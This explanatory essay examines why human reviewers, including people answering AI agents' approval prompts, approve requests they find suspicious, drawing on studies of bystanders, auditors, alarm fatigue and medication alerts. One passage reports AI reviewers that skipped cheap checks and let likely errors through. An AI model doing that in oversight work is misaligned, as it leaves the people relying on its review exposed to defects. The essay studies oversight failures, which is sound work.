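# Why human reviewers approve requests they find suspicious

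## Noticing a problem and refusing a request are different steps

A reviewer is a person who must approve or refuse a request before it takes effect. Bank tellers review withdrawals, pharmacists review prescriptions, and customer service staff review callers' requests for refunds or new passwords. A newer kind of reviewer supervises an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Many agents show an approval prompt, a message that pauses the agent until a person allows or denies its next action. The requester is whoever makes the request, such as a customer, caller, patient, colleague or AI agent. Bad requests often get through because the reviewer failed to spot the problem, as people usually assume, but reviewers also approve requests they think may be wrong, and better detection does little to prevent that.

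In a fraud reported in early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. According to the police account relayed by Dezeen, he felt reassured because the others on the call "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". He discovered the fraud when he checked with headquarters, which he could presumably have done before the first transfer.

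The employee seems to have stopped suspecting the request during the call, so he may have thought it was genuine by the time he sent the money. Whether he approved a request he found suspicious depends on whether we count his earlier suspicion or only what he believed when he paid.

### From a warning sign to a stopped request

Around 1970 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley proposed a model of why witnesses to an emergency often fail to help. EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* lists its five steps: a bystander must notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, decide that they have a responsibility to act, decide what to do, and then manage to do it. Researchers have since built a study of bank staff on the model, and it carries over to reviewers in general with little change:

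1. The reviewer notices a warning sign, an observable feature more common in bad requests than in good ones, such as a payment to an unfamiliar account.
2. The reviewer reads the sign as possible wrongdoing. This is suspicion: the reviewer's own belief, short of certainty, that the request may be wrong.
3. The reviewer accepts that dealing with it is their job and not someone else's.
4. The reviewer knows what to do. Outright refusal is one option. Another is a hold, a temporary stop that delays the request for checking without rejecting it. A third is escalation, which passes the decision to another person or a higher level.
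5. The reviewer does it.

A breakdown at any of the five can produce a miss, a bad request that goes through whether or not anyone suspected it.

The best-known experiment behind the model concerns the third step. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had participants overhear an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, while others believed that one or four other people could hear it too. Participants who believed others were listening felt less personal responsibility and were slower to report the seizure. They had all heard the same thing, and they couldn't see the other listeners to judge how calm they looked. Measures of personality and background generally did not predict who helped, which is some reason to look at a reviewer's situation before their character.

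Later evidence complicates the popular version of this finding. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video footage of public conflicts in three places, in which the chance that at least one bystander intervened was about 90%, and highest where the most people were around. Both results can be true. If each of ten onlookers has only a 25% chance of intervening, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A crowded street can therefore be fairly safe even if each person is unlikely to intervene. A payment request may go to only two or three people, and they may not decide independently, because each can take another's approval as settling the matter.

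In the summer of 2009, Daiwa Capital Markets Europe, the London subsidiary of a Japanese investment bank, was holding $204 million for Singularis, a company that managed the personal assets of the Saudi businessman Maan Al Sanea. His other businesses were in well-publicised trouble. *Bank liable for breach of Quincecare duty* (Henschen, 2018) reports that on 5 June the head of compliance emailed colleagues asking them to take care over the account and telling them to bring any doubts to the compliance or legal team. Between 12 June and 27 July, Daiwa received eight requests to pay the money out to other businesses connected with Al Sanea, and it paid them all, many without further enquiry. Staff did question the largest, for $180 million. According to Ganguly and Kirby, in *Singularis v Daiwa*, staff received two conflicting explanations and supporting documents dated after the payment request,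 but they still made the payment.

Both sides later accepted in court that Al Sanea was acting fraudulently, and Singularis's liquidators won a negligence claim against Daiwa. The Court of Appeal's *Singularis Holdings Ltd v Daiwa Capital Markets Europe Ltd* (2018) repeats the trial judge's finding that everyone at the bank assumed someone else was investigating and nobody checked, which is a failure at the third step. The fourth step failed too. According to Henschen's summary, the judge held that staff had not understood what they needed to do because management had not properly explained it. It is much less clear that any individual suspected fraud. The judge rejected the claim of dishonesty and did not think staff had turned a blind eye. An organisation can therefore have a written warning and a pointed question on file without any individual approver having the suspicion those papers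 seem to imply.

Auditors, who check a company's accounts and can press it to correct them, have separate terms for noticing a problem and acting on it. *Professional skepticism through audit praxis* describes a model that Nelson published in 2009, in which sceptical judgement means recognising that there may be an issue, and sceptical action means changing one's behaviour as a result.

Ortegren, Downen and Kim (2022), in *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action*, measured judgement and action separately in an experiment with senior auditors from the largest accounting firms. The judgement score combined how early the auditors formed their judgements, how likely they thought a misstatement was, how high they put the risk of a material one, and how reliable they found the client's explanations. The action score combined how likely they were to propose an adjustment to the accounts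 and how large it would be. The auditors scored lower on action than on judgement. This comparison needs some caution because the scores measure different things, and putting them on a common scale does not make a given level of doubt equivalent to the same level of adjustment. Auditors with modest doubts may also be right to propose only modest adjustments.

More tellingly, judgement and its link to action varied with different factors. Auditors who identified more with the client had lower scores for judgement. Among auditors more committed to their profession, judgement and action went together more closely. If suspicion always led to action, professional commitment could not strengthen the link between them. *How do Auditors Move from Skeptical Judgment to Skeptical Action?* (2019) studies the same gap through repeated interviews with eight experienced auditors, using the psychologist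 Albert Bandura's idea of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a given action. Eight people are too few to show how common the gap is, but self-efficacy fits the last two steps of the chain well, because an auditor may see the problem and doubt their ability to act on it.

### Two reviewers with the same record

The chain reduces to a short piece of arithmetic. The refusal rate given suspicion is the share that a reviewer stops out of the bad requests they suspect. Then:

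**share of bad requests stopped = share suspected × refusal rate given suspicion**

This is exact only if the reviewer never stops a bad request without suspecting it. In practice, reviewers stop some bad requests by luck, for instance because the requester left a box blank, and a full account would add those as a separate term. If we ignore luck, we can compare two reviewers who each face 100 bad requests.

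| Per 100 bad requests | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 25 | 80 |
| Refusal rate given suspicion | 80% | 25% |
| Stopped | 20 | 20 |
| Suspected but approved | 5 | 60 |
| Approved without suspicion | 75 | 20 |

Their manager finds 20 refusals and 80 misses for each reviewer in the approval records. The manager can't tell from these figures whether a reviewer rarely notices the problem or usually notices it and approves the request anyway.

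Now suppose the manager buys training in how to spot bad requests, and both reviewers come to suspect all 100. Reviewer A, who still refuses 80% of what they suspect, goes from stopping 20 to stopping 80. Reviewer B goes from 20 to only 25. Suppose instead that the manager makes refusing so easy that both reviewers stop everything they suspect. Reviewer B now stops 80 and Reviewer A stops 25. Each remedy helps one reviewer a lot and the other little. In general, raising the suspicion rate by one percentage point stops more requests when the refusal rate is higher, and vice versa, so it makes sense to work on the lower rate first.

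In practice, the two numbers probably do not change independently. Training that teaches Reviewer A to suspect three times as many requests will add many faint suspicions to a few strong ones, and people are less likely to act on faint ones. The formula also leaves out legitimate requests. A reviewer who refuses everybody stops every bad request but also causes a false alarm (a legitimate request stopped or questioned) with every good one. Some of Reviewer B's 60 approvals may have been reasonable, if the suspicion behind them was below the refusal threshold, the probability of wrongdoing above which stopping a request does less expected harm than approving it. A manager can therefore use a low refusal rate given suspicion to see where the misses arise, but not to determine whether the reviewer was wrong to approve.

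### Finding out whether a reviewer suspected anything

An organisation can count its refusals, but it can't directly observe whether a reviewer was suspicious. Researchers have three main ways of measuring suspicion, and each biases the results in a different way.

Researchers can ask before the reviewer decides. In *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018) gave participants 40 emails, some genuine and some phishing (fraudulent messages meant to trick the recipient). For each one, participants indicated how malicious it seemed and what they would do with it, such as keep it or trash it. Because the researchers knew which emails were bad, a design like this can supply both numbers in the formula. However, both are likely to come out too high. The question puts people on guard, so someone rating 40 emails for malice will suspect more of them than someone clearing an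 inbox. Having just called an email malicious, participants may also feel bound to trash it for consistency, and in a study they don't risk offending the sender.

Asking reviewers afterwards whether they were suspicious doesn't affect their decision, but by then they may know how things turned out. Hindsight makes people remember vague unease as definite suspicion, and it makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. Self-interest can also bias their memory in either direction. Reviewers who want to seem sharp will remember having doubts, while those who face discipline or a lawsuit have good reason to remember none, since approving a request they believed to be fraudulent is worse than being fooled by it. The police account of the Arup employee's early suspicion is this kind of retrospective evidence.

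Judges work in hindsight too. The trial judge in the Daiwa case, who saw all the signs together and knew the outcome, wrote of "obvious, even glaring, signs" of fraud. Ganguly and Kirby explain that the legal test is whether the bank had reasonable grounds to believe that a payment was an attempt at misappropriation. The liquidators could therefore win in negligence without proving that anyone had actually suspected one, which makes a finding of liability poor evidence of what the staff believed.

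The last method is to read what people wrote at the time. Hindsight cannot have influenced an email sent on 5 June 2009, a week before the first payment request. But people write messages with a reader in mind, and many suspicions are never written down, particularly in organisations where staff worry about who might read them later. The author may not be the person who approves the request, as seems to have been the case at Daiwa. General advice to be careful with a client also doesn't show that the writer believed a particular payment was a theft. Investigators tend to collect such messages after a disaster and leave out equally worried emails about requests that turned out to be fine, which makes the worry look more accurate than it was.

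Watching what reviewers do can be a badly misleading way to judge whether they have noticed a problem. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing AI agents and separately measured how well they thought they were doing, what checks they carried out, and whether they caught the defects. Participants did check the agents' work, but their checks never gave them the evidence they needed to detect a defect with no obvious symptoms. Their confidence stayed flat across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Like Reviewer A, they were busy and felt sure, and had no suspicion to act on.

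### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

The chain describes how a request gets stopped. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what must be true of the person for that to happen reliably. They write about people who supervise AI systems, and they argue that such a person is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does nothing fails the test, and so does a workplace that ignores the person's objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options".
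- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. They need not know everything.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on any of the available actions and follow through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their attention on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other interests.

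Sterz and colleagues use "moral responsibility" to mean the first three together, so their shorthand for effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. This is awkward for employers, because a reviewer who had no real power to refuse was not, on this account, morally responsible for failing to stop the request, even if their name is on the approval form.

Reviewer A most obviously lacks epistemic access. Reviewer B could lack any of the four conditions, including full epistemic access, because B may know that something is wrong but not what to do about it. The conditions also don't seem to be independent in practice. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, as one would expect, and also felt less knowledgeable. Participants reported how they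 felt and were not tested on what they knew, but the result raises the possibility that a reviewer with no power to refuse will also come to feel unable to judge.

Intentions are the hardest of the four for a designer to influence. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Sometimes the job itself creates the conflict. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also correct a system's unfairness to the others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that anyone using an AI agent is in a similar position, because they must judge whether the next action is safe while also wanting the task finished.

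Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder the four conditions, including training, exhaustion, time pressure and role conflicts. They do not claim that the list is complete, and it omits pressure from the requester. That omission is understandable in a paper about supervising machines, but a teller or pharmacist has to answer while the requester waits at the counter.

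## How a reviewer weighs a doubt

A reviewer who stopped every request that made them slightly uneasy would stop many honest people, so they have to decide how much doubt is enough to stop a request. That depends on how likely the request is to be bad, and on how much harm would come from approving a bad one or stopping an honest one.

### The refusal threshold

Let p be the probability that a request is bad, F the cost of stopping a good request (a false alarm) and L the cost of approving a bad one (a loss). To keep things simple, suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Approving a request then has an expected cost of p × L, since the loss happens only if the request is bad. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Stopping is cheaper when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

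**stop when p > F / (F + L)**

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If approving a bad request is 99 times as harmful as stopping a good one, the threshold is 1%, and the reviewer should stop even a request they are 98% sure is good.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the same rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and the treatment can harm a healthy person. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the doctor's threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the net harm of treating someone who isn't. Replacing B with L and H with F gives F/(F + L).

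According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have rarely used the model because its thresholds often seem implausible compared with the ones they use in practice. One explanation they explore is that people weigh the same outcomes differently. A patient who dreads a drug's side effects should want a higher probability of disease before taking it than a patient who doesn't mind them. We can therefore use the formula to work out what someone should do given how bad each outcome would be, but we can't predict what they will do without knowing how bad the outcomes seem to them, and even that may not be enough.

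### One request in a thousand

Suppose the base rate, the share of all requests that are bad, is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that one warning sign, such as a recent change of bank details, appears in 80% of bad requests and 5% of good ones.

| Per 100,000 requests | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| With the warning sign | 80 | 4,995 |
| Without it | 20 | 94,905 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |

The sign is 16 times as common in bad requests as in good ones. Even so, only 80 of the 5,075 requests with the sign are bad, or about 1.6%.

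Whether a 1.6% chance that a request is bad is enough to stop it depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a false alarm costs the organisation $50 in staff time and goodwill, and approving a bad request costs it $20,000. The reviewer doesn't pay the $20,000. If they stop a good request, they face an argument with the customer and a slower queue, which we can price at, say, $20. If they approve a bad one, they face an unpleasant meeting, say $200. Employers largely set these personal costs through what they reward and punish.

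| For one flagged request | Organisation | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping a good request (F) | $50 | $20 |
| Cost of approving a bad request (L) | $20,000 | $200 |
| Refusal threshold | 0.25% | 9.1% |
| Expected cost of stopping | $49 | $20 |
| Expected cost of approving | $315 | $3 |
| Cheaper choice | Stop | Approve |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate how the organisation and the reviewer can both read the evidence correctly, agree that the probability is 1.6%, and still want opposite things. A reviewer like this would approve every request that showed only this sign.

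The same reviewer would stop a more blatant case. If a request also shows a second sign, equally informative and independent of the first, the probability that it is bad rises to about 20%, well above the 9.1% threshold. Their manager would see someone who catches obvious fraud but approves doubtful requests, and might attribute this to poor judgement.

Reviewers can often check a request before deciding. Pauker and Kassirer covered this case too, deriving two probability thresholds between which testing is the best choice. Suppose a check costs the reviewer c and always reveals the truth. Checking is better than approving when p is above c/L, and better than stopping when p is below 1 − c/F. If a phone call costs the organisation $5, it is worth making for any request with more than a 0.025% chance of being bad. If the call also costs the reviewer $5 worth of bother, they will want to make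 it only above 2.5%, so they approve the flagged request without calling. They would call if it cost them less than about $3, their expected cost of approving.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar trade-off on an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed drafts written by AI. According to the prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and letting an error through would waste 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saved time on average once the error rate passed 27/600, or 4.5%. When the stated error rate was 2%, three in four of the AI reviewers checked nothing.

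Skipping the full check made sense at that rate, but a single lookup caught 32% of the defective drafts. At 2% it would save an expected 3.8 minutes for 3 minutes' work, so the AI reviewers passed up a small gain by checking nothing. The result shows a reviewer letting known risks through because of the figures someone else assigned to them. It isn't evidence about people, who are seldom given such figures in writing.

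### What false alarms teach

Few reviewers know the base rate, so they go by their own experience. In the example, a reviewer who stops 43 flagged requests has about an even chance of having caught nobody. Reviewers also hear about a wrongly stopped request immediately, because the customer complains, whereas a wrongly approved payment may be discovered weeks later by another department. They could easily conclude that the sign is worthless, even though acting on it would save the organisation a lot of money.

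For decades, researchers have studied how people respond to unreliable alarms. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and added alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% or so used an all-or-none strategy.

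If both mistakes are equally bad, matching is worse than always choosing the better response. When 25% of alarms are true, someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* reports that people match even when money is at stake and there is no pattern to exploit, although many of them rate the all-or-none strategy as better once they hear it described.

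Matching would work very badly for the organisation in the example because it ignores L. A reviewer who stopped a random 1.6% of flagged requests would catch about one of the 80 bad ones, and would stop the same share whether a bad request cost $200 or $20,000.

There is some doubt about how many individuals really match. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) ran four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. In the first, 56 students decided whether to send a container for rework when a red light came on, and could not check whether the alarm was right. They gained two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so the threshold for acting on an alarm was about 50%. The share of alarms that were true varied between groups, from 10% to 90%.

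The group averages looked much like matching, at least where half the alarms or fewer were true, but the individual records mostly did not. Among the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one. Students who mixed their responses mostly answered more alarms than matching would predict. In the group where 10% of alarms were true, for example, they answered about 20%. Manzey and colleagues think these students were reluctant to ignore a warning.

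These results reflect how willing the students were to act on an alarm, since they could hardly overlook the red light and the researchers had told them how often it would be right. Ignoring alarms also left them more time for their other task, which they did better when fewer of the alarms were true. Any reviewer with a queue is similarly tempted to ignore warnings to save time.

In the second experiment, participants could check an alarm against other data, and as a result they left far fewer true alarms unanswered. The benefit remained when the check took more work, but giving participants another task affected it. So people who distrust an alarm won't necessarily dismiss it if they can look into it.

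False alarms do not always reduce compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* summarises driving simulator studies, some of which found that drivers comply less with collision warnings that give more false alarms, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

### When bad requests are rare

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did.

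Psychologists distinguish two possible reasons. Sensitivity is how well someone can tell a target from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before answering "present". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted towards "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, while sensitivity did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

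Some of this shift is sensible. The refusal threshold, F/(F + L), doesn't depend on the base rate, but it takes stronger evidence to reach it when bad requests are rare. In the example, the reviewer approves a flagged request because it has a 1.6% chance of being bad. If 1 request in 100 were bad instead of 1 in 1,000, a request with the same sign would have about a 14% chance of being bad, and the reviewer would stop it, even with the same F and L. The shift becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with a missed tumour or weapon.

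In these experiments, participants who answer "absent" are judging that the picture contains no weapon. They aren't recognising a weapon and then letting it through, so the shifted criterion is not an unwillingness to act. The result mostly concerns the second step from a warning sign to a stopped request, in which the reviewer reads the sign as possible wrongdoing.

Some misses happen earlier. The leading model of the effect includes a second threshold, which sets how long people search before giving up. Someone who gives up early may never look at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

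People are most likely to miss targets that are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials. The trials came from a game in which players looked for illegal items, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A fraud reviewer may face a similar problem even where fraud is fairly common overall, because a particular type of fraud can be very rare.

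Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards "absent" when participants learned after each trial whether they had been right. Participants mostly learned that no target had been present, which probably taught them how rare targets were. In some experiments without feedback, people sorting items into categories did the opposite and counted more things as belonging to the rare category. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect for reviewers who seldom learn how their decisions turned out. The effect may be more relevant to people answering an AI agent's approval prompts, who usually see at once that an action was harmless. It could contribute to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that comes with answering many prompts.

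People also respond to what is at stake. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewarding people for finding rare targets reduces the effect. The threshold formula predicts this, since a reviewer who is rewarded for catching bad requests loses more by missing one.

### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals provide a large body of evidence from real work. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may display an alert because the drug interacts with another one, the dose is unusual or the patient has an allergy. The doctor can usually override the alert and continue.

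Human reviewers usually approve requests they find suspicious. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 articles, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put the figure at 90%.

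Whether those rates are reckless depends on how many of the alerts were worth acting on. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* examined the medical records behind 382 alerts at one hospital and judged only 28 of them, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts among all alerts is probably higher. At 7.3%, ignoring an alert is the better choice unless missing a relevant one does more than about 13 times as much harm as acting on an irrelevant one. Missing a potentially fatal interaction obviously does that much harm, though missing a minor one may well not.

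When researchers have judged whether overrides were appropriate, their results have varied too widely for an average to mean much. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found studies in which reviewers considered anywhere from 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers judged most overrides of drug allergy alerts appropriate (63.4% or more), but for drug interaction alerts the figure ranged from 0% to 95%.

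*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looks more closely at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant alerts. The researchers took eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 included 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 that raised the risk of heart damage.

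An override also doesn't show that the doctor was suspicious. One doctor may click without reading, another may correctly decide that the alert doesn't apply, and a third may think the warning has merit and prescribe the drug anyway. The reasons doctors enter don't separate these cases well. Poly and colleagues found that the most common reasons were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". Monitoring can be a sensible compromise between giving a drug and withholding it, but doctors may also choose "will monitor" because it is easy to pick from a menu.

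For the same reason, a high override rate can't show that alerts have worn doctors down. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They propose looking instead for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. They add that fatigue should produce similar override rates for different kinds of alert.

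At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts led to an interception 96.9% of the time, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. Staff there weren't treating every alert as noise. But the levels presumably differed both in how serious the problem was and in how hard the alert was to get past, so we can't tell which made the difference.

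Medication alerts are also an unusual kind of review, because the doctor is reconsidering their own order. The doctor may be reluctant to change their mind, but doesn't have to refuse a colleague or tell a customer that something looks wrong.

### Rational for whom?

If the reviewer in the example is right about the probability and the costs, approving the request was not an error as far as their own interests are concerned. They compared $20 with $3 and chose $3. This is a good reason not to treat every such approval as carelessness or cowardice.

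If reviewers approve all 5,075 flagged requests, the organisation loses $1.6 million to the 80 bad ones. If they stop them all, false alarms cost it about $250,000. Approving them all therefore saves the reviewers about $84,000 worth of trouble but costs the organisation an extra $1.35 million. The organisation could compensate reviewers in full for the extra arguments and still save most of that money. It could also change their incentives. With a 1.6% chance that a flagged request is bad, a reviewer would start stopping flagged requests if a false alarm cost the reviewer less than about $3.20 instead of $20, or if a miss cost the reviewer more than about $1,250 instead of $200.

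The organisation's threshold may also be wrong. Its $50 figure for a false alarm leaves out most of the harm to an honest customer, who may miss a house purchase because a payment arrived late. If the full cost of a false alarm to everyone were above about $320, approving the flagged requests would be better overall, even with $20,000 at stake in each bad one. The reviewer would then be right to approve them, even though their reasons were selfish. The $20,000 figure can also be too low, if a fraud ruins a customer and the organisation has to refund only part of the money.

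The defence also fails for some approvals by the reviewer's own standards. People who match probabilities often agree that another strategy is better, and a reviewer whose attention wanders hasn't weighed anything. Other reviewers may misjudge the consequences of their decisions. One who has never seen a colleague disciplined for a miss may assume it never happens, and one who dreads angry customers may overestimate how many will be angry.

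One way to tell these people apart is to change the consequences of their decisions. A reviewer who has weighed those consequences should respond, for instance by stopping more requests once a false alarm becomes less unpleasant, while one who never noticed the sign should carry on as before. Much of that unpleasantness is hard to measure in money. Stopping a request may mean telling someone who is probably honest, in person or over the phone, that the reviewer doesn't quite believe them.

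## Customer service and the difficulty of refusing a person

It is hard for a customer service agent to refuse a password reset without offending the caller, because the only reason to refuse is that the caller may not be who they claim to be. However politely the agent puts it, an honest caller can work out that the agent suspects them of lying. A shop assistant who has sold out of umbrellas can turn a customer away without offending them, because the refusal has nothing to do with the customer's honesty.

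Psychologists use the term insinuation anxiety for the worry that a refusal will come across as distrust. Reviewers may also dislike being unhelpful. The two feelings usually occur together. An agent who hates being unhelpful will feel better if they can offer the caller another way to get what they need, but one who fears giving offence needs a reason for refusing that would apply to any caller.

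### Approving a request that is certainly bad

The refusal threshold in the earlier example rested on the assumption that correct decisions cost nothing. This is too optimistic for a reviewer who has to deal with the requester, because an impostor can act just as offended as an honest customer. Suppose that refusing costs the reviewer an amount s in awkwardness, whoever is asking, and that approving a bad request costs them L. If we leave out all other costs, refusing is better for the reviewer when p × L is larger than s:

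**stop when p > s / L**

With $20 of awkwardness and a $200 penalty for a miss, the threshold s/L is 10%, close to the earlier 9.1%. The two formulas differ more when refusing is very unpleasant. F/(F + L) is always below 100% if a miss carries any penalty, so a reviewer who follows it will stop any request they know is bad. But if refusing feels as bad to the reviewer as losing $250, s/L is 125%, and they will approve even a request they are certain is fraudulent. Training them to recognise fraud would not change that. Their employer would have to make refusing less unpleasant or increase the penalty for a miss.

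### Taking advice they did not trust

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), ran six experiments in which people went along with someone they distrusted. For the first, they recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh and put them in pairs of strangers, an adviser and a chooser. The chooser had to pick one of two lotteries, A or B, and then roll a die for a prize. Lottery A had better prizes, and 98% of people in an earlier test preferred it. The adviser handed over a sheet that listed all the prizes and recommended one lottery, then watched the chooser decide.

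Most of the advisers would win a prize themselves only if the chooser picked B, and the large majority of these advisers recommended B. Some kept quiet about their incentive, as instructed, while others had to write on the sheet that they would benefit if the chooser picked B. Choosers who read this warning trusted the advice less but were more likely to take it. When the adviser recommended B, 81% of warned choosers picked it, compared with 53% of those who weren't warned. The warned choosers also felt more pressure to help the adviser, were more uncomfortable turning down the recommendation, and were less pleased with their choice.

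Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. Once both people know that the adviser wants the prize, the advice amounts to asking for a favour, and a chooser who rejects it has to refuse the adviser face to face. The table shows how many choosers took B on the adviser's recommendation in four of the experiments.

| Setting | Adviser kept quiet | Adviser disclosed the incentive |
|---|---|---|
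| First experiment | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Adviser knew more about the prizes | 64% | 87% |
| Chooser decided after the adviser left | 15% | 59% |
| Chooser decided in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| Same choosers, after a private chance to change their minds | 28% | 50% |

Choosers who hadn't been warned were less likely to take B when the prizes were larger, but larger prizes made no real difference among those who had been warned. The top prize was only a $50 voucher, so we can't conclude that people would give way as easily with their savings at stake.

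In two further experiments, the choice of B depended heavily on how the choosers learned of the incentive. In one, 84% took B when the adviser disclosed the incentive, but only 52% did when they read about it in their own instructions. In the other, 92% took B when the adviser disclosed it. Among those who read about it in their instructions, 72% took B when told that the adviser knew they had this information, and 47% did when told that the adviser did not know. Trust in the advice was about the same in all three groups. The choosers had the same information and similar doubts, but far more of them complied when refusing would have looked like a personal rebuff.

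The experiment on private decisions is the most relevant to reviewers. When the incentive was disclosed, 88% of choosers took B while the adviser watched. After the adviser left and the choosers looked at the prizes again, 43% of those who had taken B switched, leaving 50% with B. Without disclosure, 28% took B and none of them switched. Each group had only about 25 people, so the gap between the 50% who ended with B after disclosure and the 59% who took B when they decided only in private means little.

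All the participants knew beforehand that the choosers would get a second chance. Some choosers may have said yes to the adviser while planning to switch, much as a reviewer might agree to a request and then quietly put a hold on it. However, about as many choosers complied in the experiments without a second chance. The privacy was also incomplete, because the adviser would learn the choice a few days later by whether a voucher arrived. This may be partly why so many choosers still took the worse lottery in private, though some may have wanted the adviser to have the voucher.

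Sah and colleagues argue that most of the compliance was reluctant, since choosers were less willing to help when the adviser wasn't there. Their evidence on distrust is better than most because they asked about trust as well as recording the choice. Choosers answered before they rolled the die, so a disappointing prize couldn't have affected their answers. But they answered after choosing, so they may have described their feelings in a way that justified their choice.

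Choosers gave up their own prize, whereas a service agent who approves a bad request gives away something that belongs to someone else. That could make the agent more careful, out of duty, or less careful, because the loss isn't theirs. The advisers were also open about what they wanted, which impostors are not. The experiments show that people will comply with someone they distrust and that they do so less in private, but not how often service agents do it.

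A warning doesn't always make people suspicious. *The paradox of disclosure*, a review by Sah (2023), describes cases in which people trust an adviser more after learning of a conflict of interest, because they take the conflict as a sign of expertise.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

People who have never had to refuse such a request tend to underestimate how hard it is. Sommers and Bohns, in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would take them out of the room "to check for some things". The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes. All but three students handed over their phones.

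Another 100 students only imagined the same request from the same experimenter. Of these, 27.6% thought they would comply, and 14.1% thought a reasonable person would. The students who had received the request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others expected to feel.

People also underestimate compliance outside the laboratory. Over six months in 2006, police in Los Angeles asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered people online a $1 bonus for guessing what percentage had agreed, the average guess was about 65%. In *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) extended the work to other types of search and consequences, and to a different sample.

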